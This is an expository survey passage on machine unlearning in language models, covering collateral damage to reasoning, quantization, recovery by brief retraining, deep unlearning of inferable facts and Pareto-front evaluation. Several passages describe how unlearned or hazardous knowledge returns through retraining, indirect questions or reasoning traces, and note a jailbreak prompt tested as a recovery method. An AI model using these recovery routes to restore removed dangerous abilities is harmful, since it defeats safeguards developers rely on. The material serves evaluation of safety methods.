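Some abilities appear only once a model's pre-training loss falls below a certain level. Unlearning raises the loss, so it might push the model back above that level. If so, an unlearned model should score about as well as a pre-training checkpoint with the same loss, and the abilities that appeared last should disappear first.

The evidence from Yi-6B is against a simple version of this idea, because the model did better at mathematics in the case where its loss was far higher. After 100 requests with NPO at the lower learning rate, its perplexity on retained text was 1,111, but it still solved 37.5% of GSM8K problems. After six requests at the higher rate, its perplexity was only 10.7, but it solved 24.7%.

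Scores also differed widely between models with nearly the same loss, so loss did not predict them. After the runs with six requests at the higher rate, Xu and colleagues retrained the models from all six of their main methods. The retrained models' perplexity on retained text was between 11.4 and 11.6, but their GSM8K scores ranged from 1.6% to 28.9%.

One reason may be that unlearning raises the loss much more on some tokens than on others. The NPO model with a perplexity of 1,111 still had an accuracy of 52.3% on the retained text, down from 65.5% before unlearning, so much of the increase probably comes from a minority of tokens to which the model assigns extremely low probabilities. A threshold could still exist for the loss on the tokens that matter for reasoning, but these experiments didn't measure it.

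### Damaged attention heads

In small models, a few attention heads can determine whether the model solves a simple task, such as copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Multi-step reasoning may depend on such heads more than most tasks do, because each step uses results from earlier ones. If unlearning changed what these heads attend to, the model could fail many reasoning tasks at once even though it retained the relevant facts.

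Researchers could test this with activation patching, by replacing a few of the unlearned model's attention patterns with the original model's. If this restored the unlearned model's reasoning, and patching the same number of randomly chosen heads did not, the explanation would have strong support. No published study appears to have tried this on an unlearned model.

### Answers in an unusable form

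A model may also fail because it repeats itself, stops early or never states an answer. It has more chances to do this in a long solution than in a multiple-choice question, which may need only one letter. Signs of this kind of failure would be correct intermediate results in failed answers, multiple-choice scores well below chance, and recovery when the tester supplies the start of the expected answer.

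Some of Xu and colleagues' scores seem to depend on how the model writes its answers. Before unlearning, their Qwen-2.5-7B solved 80.1% of GSM8K but only 9.0% of the harder MATH problems. After it unlearned six sets of mathematics problems with NPO, its GSM8K score fell to 71.8% while its MATH score rose to 24.1%. The training is more likely to have changed how the model wrote its answers, so that the scoring program recognised more of them, than to have made the model better at mathematics.

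### What quantization breaks first

Quantization, which stores parameters with fewer bits, changes them without targeting any particular ability. An ability that fails under both quantization and unlearning is probably sensitive to many kinds of parameter changes.

*Do Emergent Abilities Exist in Quantized Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested in-context learning, chain-of-thought reasoning and instruction following in LLaMA models, which normally use 16 bits per parameter. All three abilities survived at four bits but deteriorated badly at two. On open-ended questions testing instruction following, the 30-billion-parameter model's score fell from 87% of GPT-3.5's to 53%. The table shows results for the other two abilities in the smallest, 30-billion-parameter and largest models.

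| Model | Bits | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, five examples | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 16 | 29.2% | 35.2% | 13.1% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 4 | 31.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 2 | 2.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 16 | 53.7% | 58.4% | 34.7% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 4 | 53.7% | 57.3% | 35.4% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 2 | 3.7% | 26.1% | 0.2% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 4 | 57.1% | 63.0% | 48.5% |
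| LLaMA, 65 billion | 2 | 9.0% | 22.6% | 0.8% |

At two bits, the 30-billion-parameter model failed partly because of the answer format. It scored 3.7% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was mostly not giving valid options. Five examples in the prompt raised the score to 26.1%, which suggests that they restored the format but not the ability to pick the right answer.

The two-bit models also failed in different ways on a word problem about the number of letters in two sisters' names. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote gibberish, and the 13-billion one gave a wrong number with no reasoning. The 30-billion one wrote a chain of thought but calculated 6 − 4 = 4. A near-zero score on GSM8K can therefore mean anything from a model that no longer writes English to one that makes arithmetic mistakes.

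These experiments offer only slight support for the idea about attention heads. In the two-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the feed-forward layers, which process each token's information separately, at 16 bits raised the MMLU score from 3.8% to 22.5%. But those layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters, and 22.5% is no better than guessing. The researchers got better results with less memory by protecting only part of the feed-forward layers and two kinds of attention matrix. In the 7-billion-parameter model, these were the query and key matrices, which determine what each head attends to.

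Quantizing models to four bits lowers their scores more on harder mathematics. In *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) quantized newer Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. With one four-bit method, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell only from 80.0% to 79.5% on GSM8K, but from 50.7% to 46.4% on MATH and from 10.0% to 1.1% on AIME. The AIME scores are multiples of 1/90, so the model went from nine correct answers to one.

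The researchers used a panel of language models, with human checks, to find the first wrong step in each failed solution. Errors tended to start early and carry through to the final answer. Quantization mainly increased errors in method and calculation, with a smaller effect on the model's understanding of the problem. This fits the compounding explanation, but not the assumption that quantization affects all steps equally. If it did, the fall in the logarithm of accuracy on MATH would be a roughly fixed multiple of the fall on GSM8K across models. Instead, the fall on MATH was 1.6 times as large in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 4.9 times as large in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Steps where the right token is only slightly more probable than the alternatives probably fail first, and harder problems may contain more of them.

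Large reasoning models can be surprisingly robust to quantization, despite their long answers. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model lost 0.8 points on average with its weights stored at four bits, and about 3 points at three bits. The 1.5-billion-parameter version lost 1.4 points at four bits and more than 10 at three.

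The same study also quantized the results that a model stores for earlier tokens. Quantizing them to four bits sometimes lowered the larger models' scores on 120 AIME problems by less than one point, even though their answers ran to over 10,000 tokens. If quantization had added a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal error at each token, their success rate would have fallen by nearly two-thirds. Either quantization caused errors extremely rarely, or the models recovered from most of them.

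At lower precision, the models tended to write longer answers, and extra reasoning improved their scores less than it did at full precision. The researchers suspect that errors build up along the sequence. The training method may matter too. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on the AIME problems at three bits, while the distilled model of the same size lost 10.

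### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

To find out whether unlearning had erased or suppressed an ability, Xu and colleagues briefly retrained the unlearned models. They used no more examples than the forget set contained, taken from the forget set itself, the retain set or unrelated text. If $E(\theta,T)$ is a model's score on task $T$, and $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ are its parameters originally, after unlearning and after retraining, then the two losses are

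$$\Delta_u(T)=E(\theta_0,T)-E(\theta_u,T),\qquad \Delta_r(T)=E(\theta_0,T)-E(\theta_r,T).$$

They call forgetting catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on both the target and retained tasks, and non-catastrophic if it is close to zero on retained tasks. Forgetting is reversible if $\Delta_r$ is close to zero on the target, and irreversible if a large loss remains. Developers want irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, which permanently removes the target and leaves everything else intact.

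These definitions apply the recovery test only to the target, but the GSM8K results allow the same test for collateral damage. After 100 requests with gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, Yi-6B solved no GSM8K problems. Brief retraining on the abstracts and code raised its score to 39.9%, slightly above the original. Such brief training on that text is very unlikely to have taught the model to solve school word problems, so most of the ability must have remained in its parameters.

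Qwen-2.5-7B made a similarly striking recovery. Gradient ascent on six sets of mathematics problems at a low learning rate reduced its GSM8K score from 80.1% to zero, and retraining raised it to 83.2%. The retraining data was also mathematics, so it could have taught the model something new. But after unlearning at a learning rate ten times as high, retraining on the same amount of mathematics raised the score to only 1.1%, so a short course of mathematics was clearly not enough by itself to restore the score.

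Failure to recover is harder to interpret, because retraining can itself damage the model. After six requests with NPO at the highest rate, Yi-6B still solved 24.7% of GSM8K problems, but after retraining it solved only 2.0%. With gradient difference, retraining lowered the score from 37.8% to 7.3%. Neither drop is good evidence that unlearning had erased the ability, since the model was better at mathematics before retraining.

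Xu and colleagues also looked for signs of recoverability inside the models. They found the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most in each layer, and measured how far the average activation had moved in that plane. With $p_i$ as its position in layer $i$ of $L$, the mean distance is

$$d=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left\|p_i^{\text{unlearned}}-p_i^{\text{original}}\right\|.$$

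In Yi-6B, gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ produced an average distance of 11.5 on the forget set, and the model recovered. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the distance was 133 and the model did not recover. Accuracy on the forget set was very low in both cases, so the distance distinguished them better than accuracy did.

How far unlearning moves the activations is not a reliable guide to recovery in every model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a gradient ascent run moved them by 2.6 and reduced forget-set accuracy to zero, but retraining restored it to 77.2%. An NPO run moved them by only 1.3, and accuracy recovered from 20.6% to 43.6%. The measure may work better for comparing different strengths of one method than for comparing methods.

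### What quick recovery implies

A score taken straight after unlearning can greatly overstate a model's permanent loss of ability. Users still experience the loss, though, and better prompts may not help. In another Yi-6B run, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero. Rephrased questions, a jailbreak prompt, five examples and four-bit quantization all left accuracy at or near zero. It recovered, to 78.2%, only after brief retraining made small changes to the parameters.

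Quantized models can also recover with little training. In Li and colleagues' experiments, 332 examples and a few minutes on one graphics processor brought four-bit models close to their original accuracy in mathematics. Two-bit models recovered less fully. Fine-tuning raised the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model's MMLU score from 22.6% to 44.4%, far short of the 63.0% it had at four bits.

Retraining a model to repair its lost abilities can also bring back what it was meant to forget. In the Yi-6B run where accuracy had fallen to zero, retraining on text from the retain set raised accuracy on the forget set to 75.9%, and unrelated text raised it to 65.7%. Much of this may be a general ability to predict abstracts and code, which a model trained without the forget set would also have. Retraining on the forget set itself was much faster. A tenth of the full amount raised accuracy to 67.3%,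 while the same amount of retain-set or unrelated text had almost no effect.

*Position* (2026) argues that a model's outputs alone can't show whether unlearning has removed the influence of the forget set. A model may have learned a general way of reasoning from the unwanted examples, and that skill could survive even if the model no longer repeats any of them. If unlearning suppresses abilities rather than erasing them, lost reasoning may be easy to restore, but so may a dangerous ability.

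Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting, targeted forgetting with a method called WAGLE, which updates only the parameters that most influence the target. When they combined it with gradient difference, Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8%. Retraining on half of the retain set raised it to only 46.9%, a result they call "seemingly irreversible". But accuracy on retained text had also fallen by almost ten points, and this test did not include retraining on the forget set.

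### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether emergent abilities are more fragile under unlearning than other abilities. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) comes closest. Grokking occurs when a model that has already memorised its training data learns, after much more training, to handle new data well. Models that had grokked forgot 6–8% more effectively and performed 10–20% better on retained data than models that had not. The paper attributes this to a more modular internal organisation. If so, an ability that appears late need not be fragile. But the paper compares whole models, so it doesn't show which abilities within one model fail first.

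A direct test would need to compare abilities that emerged differently but are scored the same way. MMLU and the reading test RACE would make a good pair because both use multiple-choice questions, but only MMLU had a loss threshold in Du and colleagues' models. Researchers could have one of those models unlearn something unrelated to either test, increasing the strength of the unlearning in small steps. If emergent abilities are more fragile, the model's MMLU score should fall to the level of guessing at a lower strength than its RACE score.

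The experiment would also need tasks of different lengths within each group, to separate the effect of emergence from that of the number of steps. Researchers would record the probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy, and check whether failed answers had a valid form. They would repeat the unlearning with several random seeds to estimate how much of the difference was chance. They would also retrain a model without the forget set to estimate how much loss to expect from the missing data. Both models would then receive the same brief further training. If the unlearned model regained an ability much faster than the retrained model improved at it, that would be good evidence that unlearning had only suppressed the ability.

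## Can a model keep its reasoning and still forget?

A model can keep its reasoning and still forget a fact, as long as it can't infer that fact from other information it has learned. If it can, unlearning has to remove some of that other information too. Existing methods tend either to leave enough for the model to infer the fact, or to damage its reasoning or its recall of related facts.

### How reasoning brings a fact back

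Suppose a developer removes from a model the fact that Anna works at Castle Bakery, but the model retains the facts that Anna works with Ben and that Ben works at Castle Bakery. The model may fail to name Anna's employer when asked directly, but it can still infer the answer from the two remaining facts. Developers want unlearning to leave reasoning intact, but the better a model reasons, the more likely it is to recover the removed fact this way.

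Whether this counts as a failure depends on the aim of the unlearning. If the aim is to match a model retrained without the one document that names Anna's employer, the unlearning has worked, because the retrained model would still know about Ben and could draw the same conclusion. Making the model forget where Ben works would then remove knowledge it should keep. But if Anna wants the model to be unable to tell people where she works, the unlearning has failed, because the model can still infer it.

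### Forgetting enough to block the inference

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call the stricter aim deep unlearning. Let $K$ be the facts that the model knows, $U$ the facts that a method removes, and $R$ a set of rules, such as "people who work together have the same employer". $\Omega$ stands for everything that follows from a set of facts by those rules. A method deeply unlearns a fact $k$ if

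$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\,R).$$

There is usually more than one way to do this. If Anna also works with Dana, who has the same employer, the model can deduce the answer in two ways, and it has to lose at least one fact from each. That gives four possible minimal sets of three facts, counting the target. One set includes Ben's and Dana's employers, even though neither person asked for that information to be removed.

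Wu and colleagues use two measures. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, calculated for the minimal set it came closest to removing. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model keeps. Any recall below 1, even 0.9, means that the model's remaining facts still imply the target, because one intact route is enough to deduce it.

The researchers tested four methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models had learned 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details about 100 invented people, and 48 rules connected the relationships. When the researchers tried to remove a single relationship, the methods either left some of the supporting facts in place or destroyed more than 20% (roughly 140) of the other facts. The methods worked better on larger models.

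Strict rules of inference understate how much a model's remaining knowledge can support a forgotten fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites also form craters, so these facts don't prove that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but they make it easy to guess correctly.

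### What it costs to remove the support

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured the cost in two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model they chose 100 facts about the Harry Potter books that it knew and that many chains of other facts supported. They searched the model's answers and internal activations for these chains, then compared three forget sets. One contained only the 100 targets, and another added all the supporting facts they had found. The third added only a minimum cut, which is the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain. If $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, the cut is

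$$C^*=\arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}u(t),$$

where $C$ ranges over all sets that break every chain. If the model is 95% sure that Anna works with Ben and 70% sure that Ben works at Castle Bakery, the cut removes Ben's employer.

In the table, "support weakened" is the average score over the chains. A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the relative drop in the model's confidence in the chain's least certain fact. "Nearby facts" is the share of related facts on which the model's answer stayed the same. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, many of which need several steps of reasoning.

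| Model | Method | Facts unlearned | Support weakened | Nearby facts | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Before unlearning | – | 0% | 100% | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Gemma | Gradient ascent | Targets only | 55.2% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemma | Gradient ascent | All support | 100% | 0% | 73.8% | 0% |
| Gemma | Gradient ascent | Minimum cut | 69.0% | 90.5% | 75.6% | 69.8% |
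| Gemma | Gradient difference | All support | 20.8% | 94.0% | 75.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma | SimNPO | All support | 80.9% | 79.0% | 73.0% | 70.6% |
| Gemma | SimNPO | Minimum cut | 68.7% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 73.8% |
| Qwen | Before unlearning | – | 0% | 100% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen | Gradient ascent | Targets only | 79.9% | 88.5% | 81.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen | Gradient ascent | All support | 96.3% | 70.7% | 81.4% | 87.4% |
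| Qwen | Gradient ascent | Minimum cut | 92.6% | 74.5% | 81.2% | 88.6% |

After Gemma unlearned all the supporting facts through gradient ascent, its BIG-Bench Hard score fell to zero, but its MMLU score dropped only about two points. MMLU scores also didn't reflect the collapse of mathematical reasoning. The BIG-Bench Hard score was far below guessing, which suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. If so, its perfect score for weakened support is poor evidence of forgetting, because a model that can't answer also gets every supporting fact wrong.

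Gradient difference kept 94% of Gemma's nearby facts but still reduced its BIG-Bench Hard score to 10.6%, so protecting facts did not protect reasoning. Qwen kept nearly all its reasoning, but 29% of its answers about nearby facts changed.

The minimum cut preserved most of Gemma's reasoning but left more of the support in place. With SimNPO, Gemma could unlearn all the support and still score 70.6% on BIG-Bench Hard. So the choice of forget loss mattered at least as much as the choice of facts.

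A further limitation is that the score for weakened support measures only whether the model still knows the premises, not whether it can infer the target from them. The search also missed many chains, finding 1,376 usable ones in Gemma compared with 2,794 in the researchers' own map of the books. Forgetting got harder with more targets, too. Averaged over five methods, the minimum cut weakened 99% of the support in Qwen for 50 targets, but only 73% for 200.

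### Rephrased and one-hop questions

A fact can also survive in a model that no longer answers the exact question it unlearned. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested 13 unlearning methods with questions that rephrased the original, reversed it, used another name for the person or required one more step of inference. If the model has unlearned the answer to "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", a one-hop question would be about the birthday of Prince Charles's son. The model needs the forgotten fact to answer this question, whereas in Anna's case it infers the forgotten fact itself.

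On one-hop questions, Llama-2-7B still had a ROUGE score (word overlap with the correct answer) above 90 after 12 of the 13 unlearning methods. A model retrained without the forget set scored 49, so most methods had removed very little. But scores near 99 are surprisingly high for a model of this size that has to connect two facts, so fine-tuning may have taught it some of these answers directly.

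The results on TOFU don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that existing methods erase only the exact wording of the target. After gradient ascent on 5% of the authors, Llama-2-7B scored 73 on the original questions and 46 on the rephrased ones, while the retrained model scored 40 and 36. The unlearned model therefore revealed less when the wording changed. The researchers had also adjusted the learning rates so that all methods kept similar utility, which probably made the unlearning mild. Much of the apparent failure to generalise is due to the model not having forgotten the target in the first place.

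Individual examples do show the effect the researchers describe. After unlearning with one method, the model wrongly named travelogues as the genre of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of TOFU's invented authors. When the question was reworded, the model correctly named French literature. The researchers also found that, in a model unlearned with gradient ascent, the first token of the correct answer rose sharply in rank in the middle layers.

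Their own method, PERMU, adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model can't tell whom the question is about. If $x$ is the original question and $x'$ the noisy one, training moves the model towards

$$p(y\mid x')-C\,p(y\mid x),$$

with $C=0.1$. This favours tokens that fit the grammar of the sentence over those that depend on knowing the person. On the rephrased TOFU questions, PERMU reduced the correct answer's probability to 30%, compared with 53% to 71% for the other methods and 12% for the retrained model. On one-hop questions its ROUGE score was still 86. The tests of retained ability covered facts about authors and the world, so they don't show whether PERMU preserves multi-step reasoning.

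### Six ways to ask indirectly

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark from August 2026, measures forgetting and reasoning together. It has six types of multi-hop question, each based on a pattern from logic. The table adapts them to Anna's case.

| Type | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical syllogism | Follow one fact to the next | In which town is Anna's employer? |
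| Modus ponens | Apply a general rule | Staff at Castle Bakery start at four. When does Anna start? |
| Leibniz's law | Recognise someone by another description | Where does Ben's sister work? (Anna is his sister.) |
| Conjunctive composition | Find what two people share | What do Anna and Dana have in common? |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Rule out the alternatives | Anna has had two employers. One was a bank. What was the other? |
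| Modus tollens | Reason back from something that isn't so | Staff at Castle Bakery start at four. Eli starts at nine. What follows? |

The facts come from MQuAKE, a dataset based on Wikidata, and from the Harry Potter books. The researchers tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, using three measures:

- **Forget quality** is $1-\text{accuracy after}/\text{accuracy before}$ on questions about the target.
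- **Robustness** is 1 minus the highest share of forgotten answers that any of the recovery tests brought back.
- **Utility** is the BIG-Bench Hard score as a share of the original model's.

One of the methods, PALU, works only on the tokens where the sensitive part of an answer begins. It evens out the logits of the most likely tokens there, so the right one is no longer favored. On MQuAKE with the Llama model, PALU reached 93.0% forget quality and 87.1% robustness, but utility fell to 49.9%. RMU kept 99.2% of utility but scored low on forget quality and robustness. Subtracting a task vector, the approach used in the programming experiment with Llama-3-8B, scored between the two. No method did well on all three measures with any model.

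The 93.0% figure may be unreliable because it doesn't match the detailed results for the same model in the next table. Robustness in that table is based on the highest reported recovery rate. A negative forget quality means accuracy rose after unlearning.

| Method | Forget quality, direct questions | Lowest of the six types | Highest of the six types | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 33.3% | 88.6% | 11.5% |
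| NPO | 71.9% | 26.8% | 63.0% | 17.7% |
| Task vector | 59.0% | 27.6% | 69.4% | 52.9% |
| PALU | 21.0% | −26.0% | 80.6% | 87.1% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 6.8% | 87.9% | 23.7% |
| Attention shifting | 5.8% | −54.8% | 72.5% | 21.1% |

PALU's robustness is consistent with the headline result, but no average of its other scores could reach 93%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The wide range within each row is better evidence for the benchmark's main point. A developer who tested only direct questions, or only one type of indirect question, could badly misjudge how much a model had forgotten.

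Some of the variation may have little to do with leaks. In one published example of modus tollens, the premises are that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that X won't learn it, and the model has to say what follows. A model that had never heard of Dumbledore could answer correctly from the question alone.

The opposite error is also possible, since a model that reasons badly will seem to have forgotten more. Multi-hop accuracy is roughly $K\times R$, where $K$ is the share of the necessary facts that the model still has and $R$ is its chance of combining them correctly. Forget quality is then

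$$1-\frac{K_{\text{after}}\,R_{\text{after}}}{K_{\text{before}}\,R_{\text{before}}}.$$

A model that keeps every fact but loses half its reasoning ability gets a forget quality of 50%. If PALU's reasoning on these questions fell as far as its BIG-Bench Hard score, 93% forget quality would mean that the model still had about 14% of the facts rather than 7%. Researchers could separate lost facts from lost reasoning by asking the same types of question about facts the model was supposed to keep.

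### Can harmless knowledge add up to a harmful ability?

Inference is a bigger problem when the target of unlearning is an ability. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may rebuild a harmful capability from harmless knowledge. A single fact can be fairly localised in a model, but a capability depends on combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different subjects. Unlearning texts about the harmful use leaves those pieces in place, and a model that reasons well might recombine them. Removing the pieces could make a model less safe, because one that no longer understands security flaws may fail to notice them in its own code.

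The paper's argument is conceptual, and it has no experiments to test it. It makes a good case that a model could rebuild forgotten knowledge, but gives little evidence of how likely this is. Rebuilding may take many correct inferences in a row, and errors compound. Unlearning could therefore be a real obstacle for a weak reasoner but become a minor one as models reason better. Some specialist knowledge comes from experiments, though, and even a strong reasoner can't deduce a measurement unless other things it knows imply it.

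Existing results don't settle how often models reconstruct unlearned knowledge by reasoning. After RMU, DeepSeek's reasoning models still revealed some hazardous knowledge in their reasoning traces, but they may have retained it rather than reconstructed it.

The argument applies much less to removing isolated records. Nothing else a model has learned is likely to imply Anna's phone number, so the minimal set contains only the number, and removing it need not weaken the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues therefore call privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning. They expect unlearning to get harder as the target moves from identifiable training examples to knowledge spread over many documents, and then to capabilities.

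Personal facts are not always isolated from other knowledge, though. Anna's employer is as personal as her phone number, but anyone who knows where her colleagues work can infer it. Before choosing a method, a developer could therefore search the model for facts that would let it infer the one being removed. If other users need many of those facts, restricting who can get the answer may do less harm than trying to make the model forget it.

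## How can forgetting be weighed against retained abilities?

The unlearning method that removes the most targeted knowledge usually also does the most damage to other abilities, so methods can rarely be ranked simply from worst to best. Researchers can use a Pareto front, a standard tool for weighing conflicting goals, to rule out any model that another model beats on every measure. The developer then chooses among the rest. But the front depends on which abilities the researchers measured and how many versions of each method they tried.

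### Dominance and the front

Let $f(\theta)$ be a model's forgetting score and $r(\theta)$ its score for retained ability, with higher values better for both. A model $\theta'$ dominates a model $\theta$ if

$$f(\theta')\ge f(\theta)\quad\text{and}\quad r(\theta')\ge r(\theta),$$

and at least one of the two is strictly greater. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other model in the comparison dominates.

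This example uses five invented models. Forgetting is the share of target questions a model can no longer answer, and reasoning is the share of multi-step problems it solves.

| Model | Forgetting | Reasoning | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes |
| C | 0.75 | 0.55 | No, B dominates it |
| D | 0.50 | 0.70 | Yes |
| E | 0.65 | 0.63 | Yes |

B forgets more than C and reasons better, so C is the worse choice on both measures. Among the other four, better reasoning comes with less forgetting. Moving from B to E, for example, gains three points of reasoning but loses 15 points of forgetting.

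A model can be on the Pareto front and still be useless. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* that a model that remembers everything perfectly is also Pareto optimal. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) found four models on the front in its tests of GPT-2 Medium on TOFU. One still leaked 99.9% of the target. Another leaked only 38% but had a perplexity of 79 on retained text, compared with 1.2 for the first. The study therefore also compares the methods under upper limits on perplexity, from 5 to 50.

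### Why a weighted sum can't find model E

A developer might try to avoid the choice by adding the two scores with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$S(\theta)=w\,f(\theta)+(1-w)\,r(\theta).$$

D scores highest if $w$ is below 0.25, B between 0.25 and 0.67, and A above that. E never scores highest, because it beats B only if $w$ is below 0.17 and beats D only if $w$ is above 0.32. On a graph of reasoning score against forgetting, a straight line from B to D passes through 0.65 at E's level of forgetting, just above E's score of 0.63. A weighted sum can't select a model that lies below a line between two others, even though a developer might prefer it to both.

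Most unlearning methods minimise a weighted sum, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. Bu and colleagues restate a standard result that any model that minimises such a sum is Pareto optimal on the two losses, because a model that dominated it would have a lower sum. They suggest that developers could trace the whole front by trying every weight. But if the front has a dent, the models inside it don't minimise any weighted sum, so a search over $\lambda$ alone would jump from one side of the dent to the other.

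This result holds only if training reaches the true minimum, which Bu and colleagues acknowledge it may not. With gradient difference there may be no minimum at all, because the forget loss has no lower limit. Also, $\lambda$ weighs losses, while the front shows test scores, and a dent in the test scores need not appear in the losses. A run that stops early or uses a different learning rate could well end up at E. Developers should therefore vary those settings as well as $\lambda$, and shouldn't assume that no model could fill a gap in the plotted front.

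Testing only a few values of $\lambda$ can also leave most of the front unexplored. Bu and colleagues ran gradient difference on TOFU with retain weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which correspond to $\lambda$ of 9, 1 and 1/9. At 0.9, Llama-2-7B still reproduced most of the text it was meant to forget (a word-overlap score of 0.81) and scored 0.85 on retained questions. At 0.5, the two scores were 0.01 and 0.32. At 0.1, both were zero. Mistral-7B had barely changed at 0.5, with both scores still about 0.94, so a weight that works for one model may have little effect on another.

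### Hypervolume

To compare methods rather than single models, researchers can run each method at many settings and measure how much of the graph its models cover. Hwang and Lim (2025), in *Controllable Machine Unlearning via Gradient Pivoting*, use the hypervolume. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of models that a method produced, $a(\theta)$ lists a model's scores and $z$ is a reference point, the hypervolume is

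$$H(\mathcal{S})=\text{volume of}\ \bigcup_{\theta\in\mathcal{S}}\{\,p : z\le p\le a(\theta)\,\}.$$

With two scores and a reference point at the origin, each model covers the rectangle between the origin and its own position, and $H$ is the total area covered, counting overlaps once. If the five invented models came from one method, D's rectangle would cover 0.50 × 0.70. E, B and A would then each add a strip to the right:

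$$H=0.50\times0.70+0.15\times0.63+0.15\times0.60+0.10\times0.40=0.5745.$$

C adds nothing, because its rectangle lies inside B's.

A method has a larger hypervolume when it offers good models at many levels of forgetting. Hwang and Lim tested this measure on image models, with 20 settings for every method in their classification experiments. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared gradient ascent with random labelling, which trains the model on wrong labels for the images to be forgotten. On average, the best gradient ascent model came closer to a retrained model, but random labelling had the larger hypervolume, 82.6 against 79.9. These averages are fairly close, but random labelling had the larger hypervolume for nine of the ten classes. A developer could reasonably choose gradient ascent to get one model that behaves like a retrained one, or random labelling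 to get a range of options.

A single number for a whole front can't show where on the front a method does well. In the invented example, removing E would lower the hypervolume by 0.0045, less than 1%. Removing A would lower it by 0.04, more than removing any other model, although A solves the fewest problems. If a developer needs a reasoning score of at least 0.50 and moves the reference point up to that level, A adds nothing to the hypervolume.

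The reference point also determines whether a model gets credit for guessing. A ruined model that guesses on MMLU still scores about 25%, and could cover a quarter of the graph if scores are measured from zero. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) avoid this by subtracting the score expected from guessing from MMLU scores. They rescale forgetting so that the original model scores 0 and the target, which is a retrained model where one exists, scores 1. They measure retained ability as a share of the original model's and cap both scores at 1.

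Capping the forgetting score matters because more forgetting isn't always better. In one of Hwang and Lim's experiments, the models had to forget a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 images. A model retrained without those images misclassified only 5% of them, since it had learned to recognise similar ones. A model that got most of them wrong would have forgotten far too much, yet an uncapped hypervolume would give it a higher score. For this experiment, Hwang and Lim report the distance from the retrained model instead of a hypervolume.

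### Counting the rivals a method beats

The Pareto Dominance Ratio, which Jiang and colleagues introduced along with PROD, is the share of rival methods that a method dominates. With $M$ as the set of methods,

$$\text{PDR}(m_i)=\frac{\text{number of methods in } M \text{ that } m_i \text{ dominates}}{|M|-1}.$$

It needs no weights or reference point. But in the invented example, B scores 25% because it dominates C, and the others all score zero, so A, D and E score no better than C even though they are on the front.

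The ratio also depends on which other models are compared. If a researcher adds three slightly worse copies of C, B dominates four of its seven rivals and its ratio rises to 57%. C dominates its three copies and gets 43%, which puts it ahead of A, D and E even though it is the only one of the original five that another model dominates. A high ratio can therefore mean that a method is good or that the study included many weak versions of the same idea. A narrow win also counts as much as a large one.

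The published values don't follow from the formula as written. Jiang and colleagues compared five methods, so every ratio should be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, but PROD's ratios were 41.8%, 70.4% and 58.0% on the three tasks. Averaging over five training runs would give only multiples of 5%. The researchers may have counted individual checkpoints from each run, in which case the ratio also depends on how many checkpoints each method contributed.

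### Comparison at equal retention

Developers often know how much ability a model has to keep. They can then set a floor and ask which model forgets most:

$$\max_\theta f(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r(\theta)\ge r_{\min}.$$

In the invented example, a floor of 0.60 selects B, a floor of 0.62 selects E, and a floor of 0.65 selects D. A floor can therefore select E, which no weighted sum could.

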